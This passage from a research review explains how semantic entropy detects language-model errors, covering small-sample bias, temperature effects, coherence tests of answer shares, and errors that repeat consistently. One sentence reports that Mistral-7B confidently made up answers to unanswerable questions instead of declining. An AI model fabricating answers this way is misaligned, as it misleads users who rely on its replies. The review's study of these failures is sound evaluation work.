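Even when answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, the entropy estimate can be too low, because a small sample can miss rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely as the first, and so on. With five possible meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 0.088, so it will appear 0.88 times on average in ten answers, and often not at all.

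Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to see. One of their methods uses the number of species seen only once. If n answers form k groups, and s of these groups have a single member, the estimated number of meanings is

k × n / (n − s).

For groups of 7, 2 and 1, this gives 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3. For groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, it gives 5 × 10/7, or about 7.1. The two invented details about Canberra add two groups to the count but almost four to the estimate. The correction makes wrong splits more harmful because it treats every answer that stands alone as a sign of more meanings to find.

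McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with Lin and colleagues' number of meanings, usually by taking the larger of the two. In a comparison of 11 methods for detecting wrong answers, only this combination, Lin and colleagues' original estimate and kernel language entropy could plausibly rank first, given the uncertainty of the results. Both versions of ordinary semantic entropy ranked somewhere between seventh and eleventh. The graded methods thus seem better than yes-or-no groups for detecting wrong answers, at least for the five language models tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters.

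For school maths problems, extra samples soon stop helping. On 250 such problems, Pishehvar and colleagues' version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 with three answers, 0.87 with five and 0.86 with ten. Each problem has one correct number, so there are fewer rare but reasonable answers for a small sample to miss.

### Sampling frequency and belief

Matta and colleagues point out that treating the largest group's share of the generated answers as the model's confidence in that group's answer requires an assumption, because how often a model produces an answer need not equal the probability it assigns to that answer being correct.

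The share also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Suppose there are three possible answers, each one token long, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35, even though the model is the same. McCabe and colleagues sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, Chejarla at 0.8, Pishehvar and colleagues at 0.7 and Matta and colleagues at 0.5, so one can't compare their entropies directly.

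Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that the usual fixed temperatures give badly calibrated probabilities for groups of answers. Optimising a single temperature improved both calibration and the ability to tell correct from incorrect answers.

Matta and colleagues tested whether the shares behave like beliefs. They used two-part questions, such as one that requires finding the city where a writer was born and then the mayor of that city. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second part right, so confidence in the whole answer should not exceed confidence in the second part when the city is given. For a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, the share of the largest group broke this rule in 31% of cases. Rewording a question changed the shares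 by 0.16 on average.

Although the shares were not coherent probabilities, they were still the most useful of the study's three measures for detecting mistakes. They separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.56 when the model stated its confidence and 0.60 when it judged its own answer true or false.

### Answers that agree and are wrong

If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times, the grouping is correct and the entropy is 0. Better entailment models cannot detect this error, because the answers do mean the same. Vipulanandan and colleagues distinguish such learned misconceptions from confabulations, which are arbitrary and change with irrelevant factors such as the random seed. Semantic entropy can detect confabulations because they vary from one answer to the next.

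Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Its AUROC was 0.58 for the language model Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the four models they compared, only slightly better than guessing. The test may make semantic entropy look worse than it is, because each question comes with correct and incorrect answers, and an entropy that depends only on the question would be the same for both.

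Classifiers using the models' internal activations did much better, with 0.94 for Qwen2-7B. This suggests that a model can contain information about an error that its answers do not reveal. But Cho and colleagues trained the classifiers on labelled answers and tested them on answers supplied with the questions, not on text the models wrote. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA were also close to guessing on three other datasets, with average AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.66.

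Unanswerable questions cause similar trouble. Bera and colleagues found that Mistral-7B consistently made up an answer to such questions instead of declining, and that none of the uncertainty measures they tested worked well.

High entropy does not prove an error either. If a model is asked to name a continent and chooses each of the seven equally often, the entropy is ln 7, or about 1.95, although every answer is correct. McCabe and colleagues therefore describe these methods as measuring the diversity of meanings, which often accompanies errors but can also occur without them.

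Differences in difficulty between problems can also make semantic entropy look more informative than it is. On artificial arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected a small model's mistakes with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. A simple rule that counted the digits and operations in each problem, without running any model, reached 0.84 and 0.83. On the school maths problems, semantic entropy reached 0.87, while the number of steps in the official solution reached only 0.65. The disagreement between answers to those problems therefore contained information about the particular problem beyond its difficulty.

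One way to expose shared errors is to ask a different model. Chejarla found that when a model's most likely answer was wrong, another sample from the same model repeated that answer 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the question set, while a model from another company did so 19% to 44% of the time. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains the difference theoretically. Semantic entropy measures only the spread of answers under one model, and leaves out the uncertainty about whether that model is the right one.

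Mixing in a second model's answers therefore improved semantic entropy. With three answers in total, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.85, above the 0.83 for ten answers from one model. Every method in this comparison could use the models' stated confidence to break ties. Chejarla also compared a model's most likely answer with its answer to a reworded prompt and with another model's answer. All three agreed on 70% of questions, but 5.4% of those answers were still wrong, compared with 23.6% of all answers.
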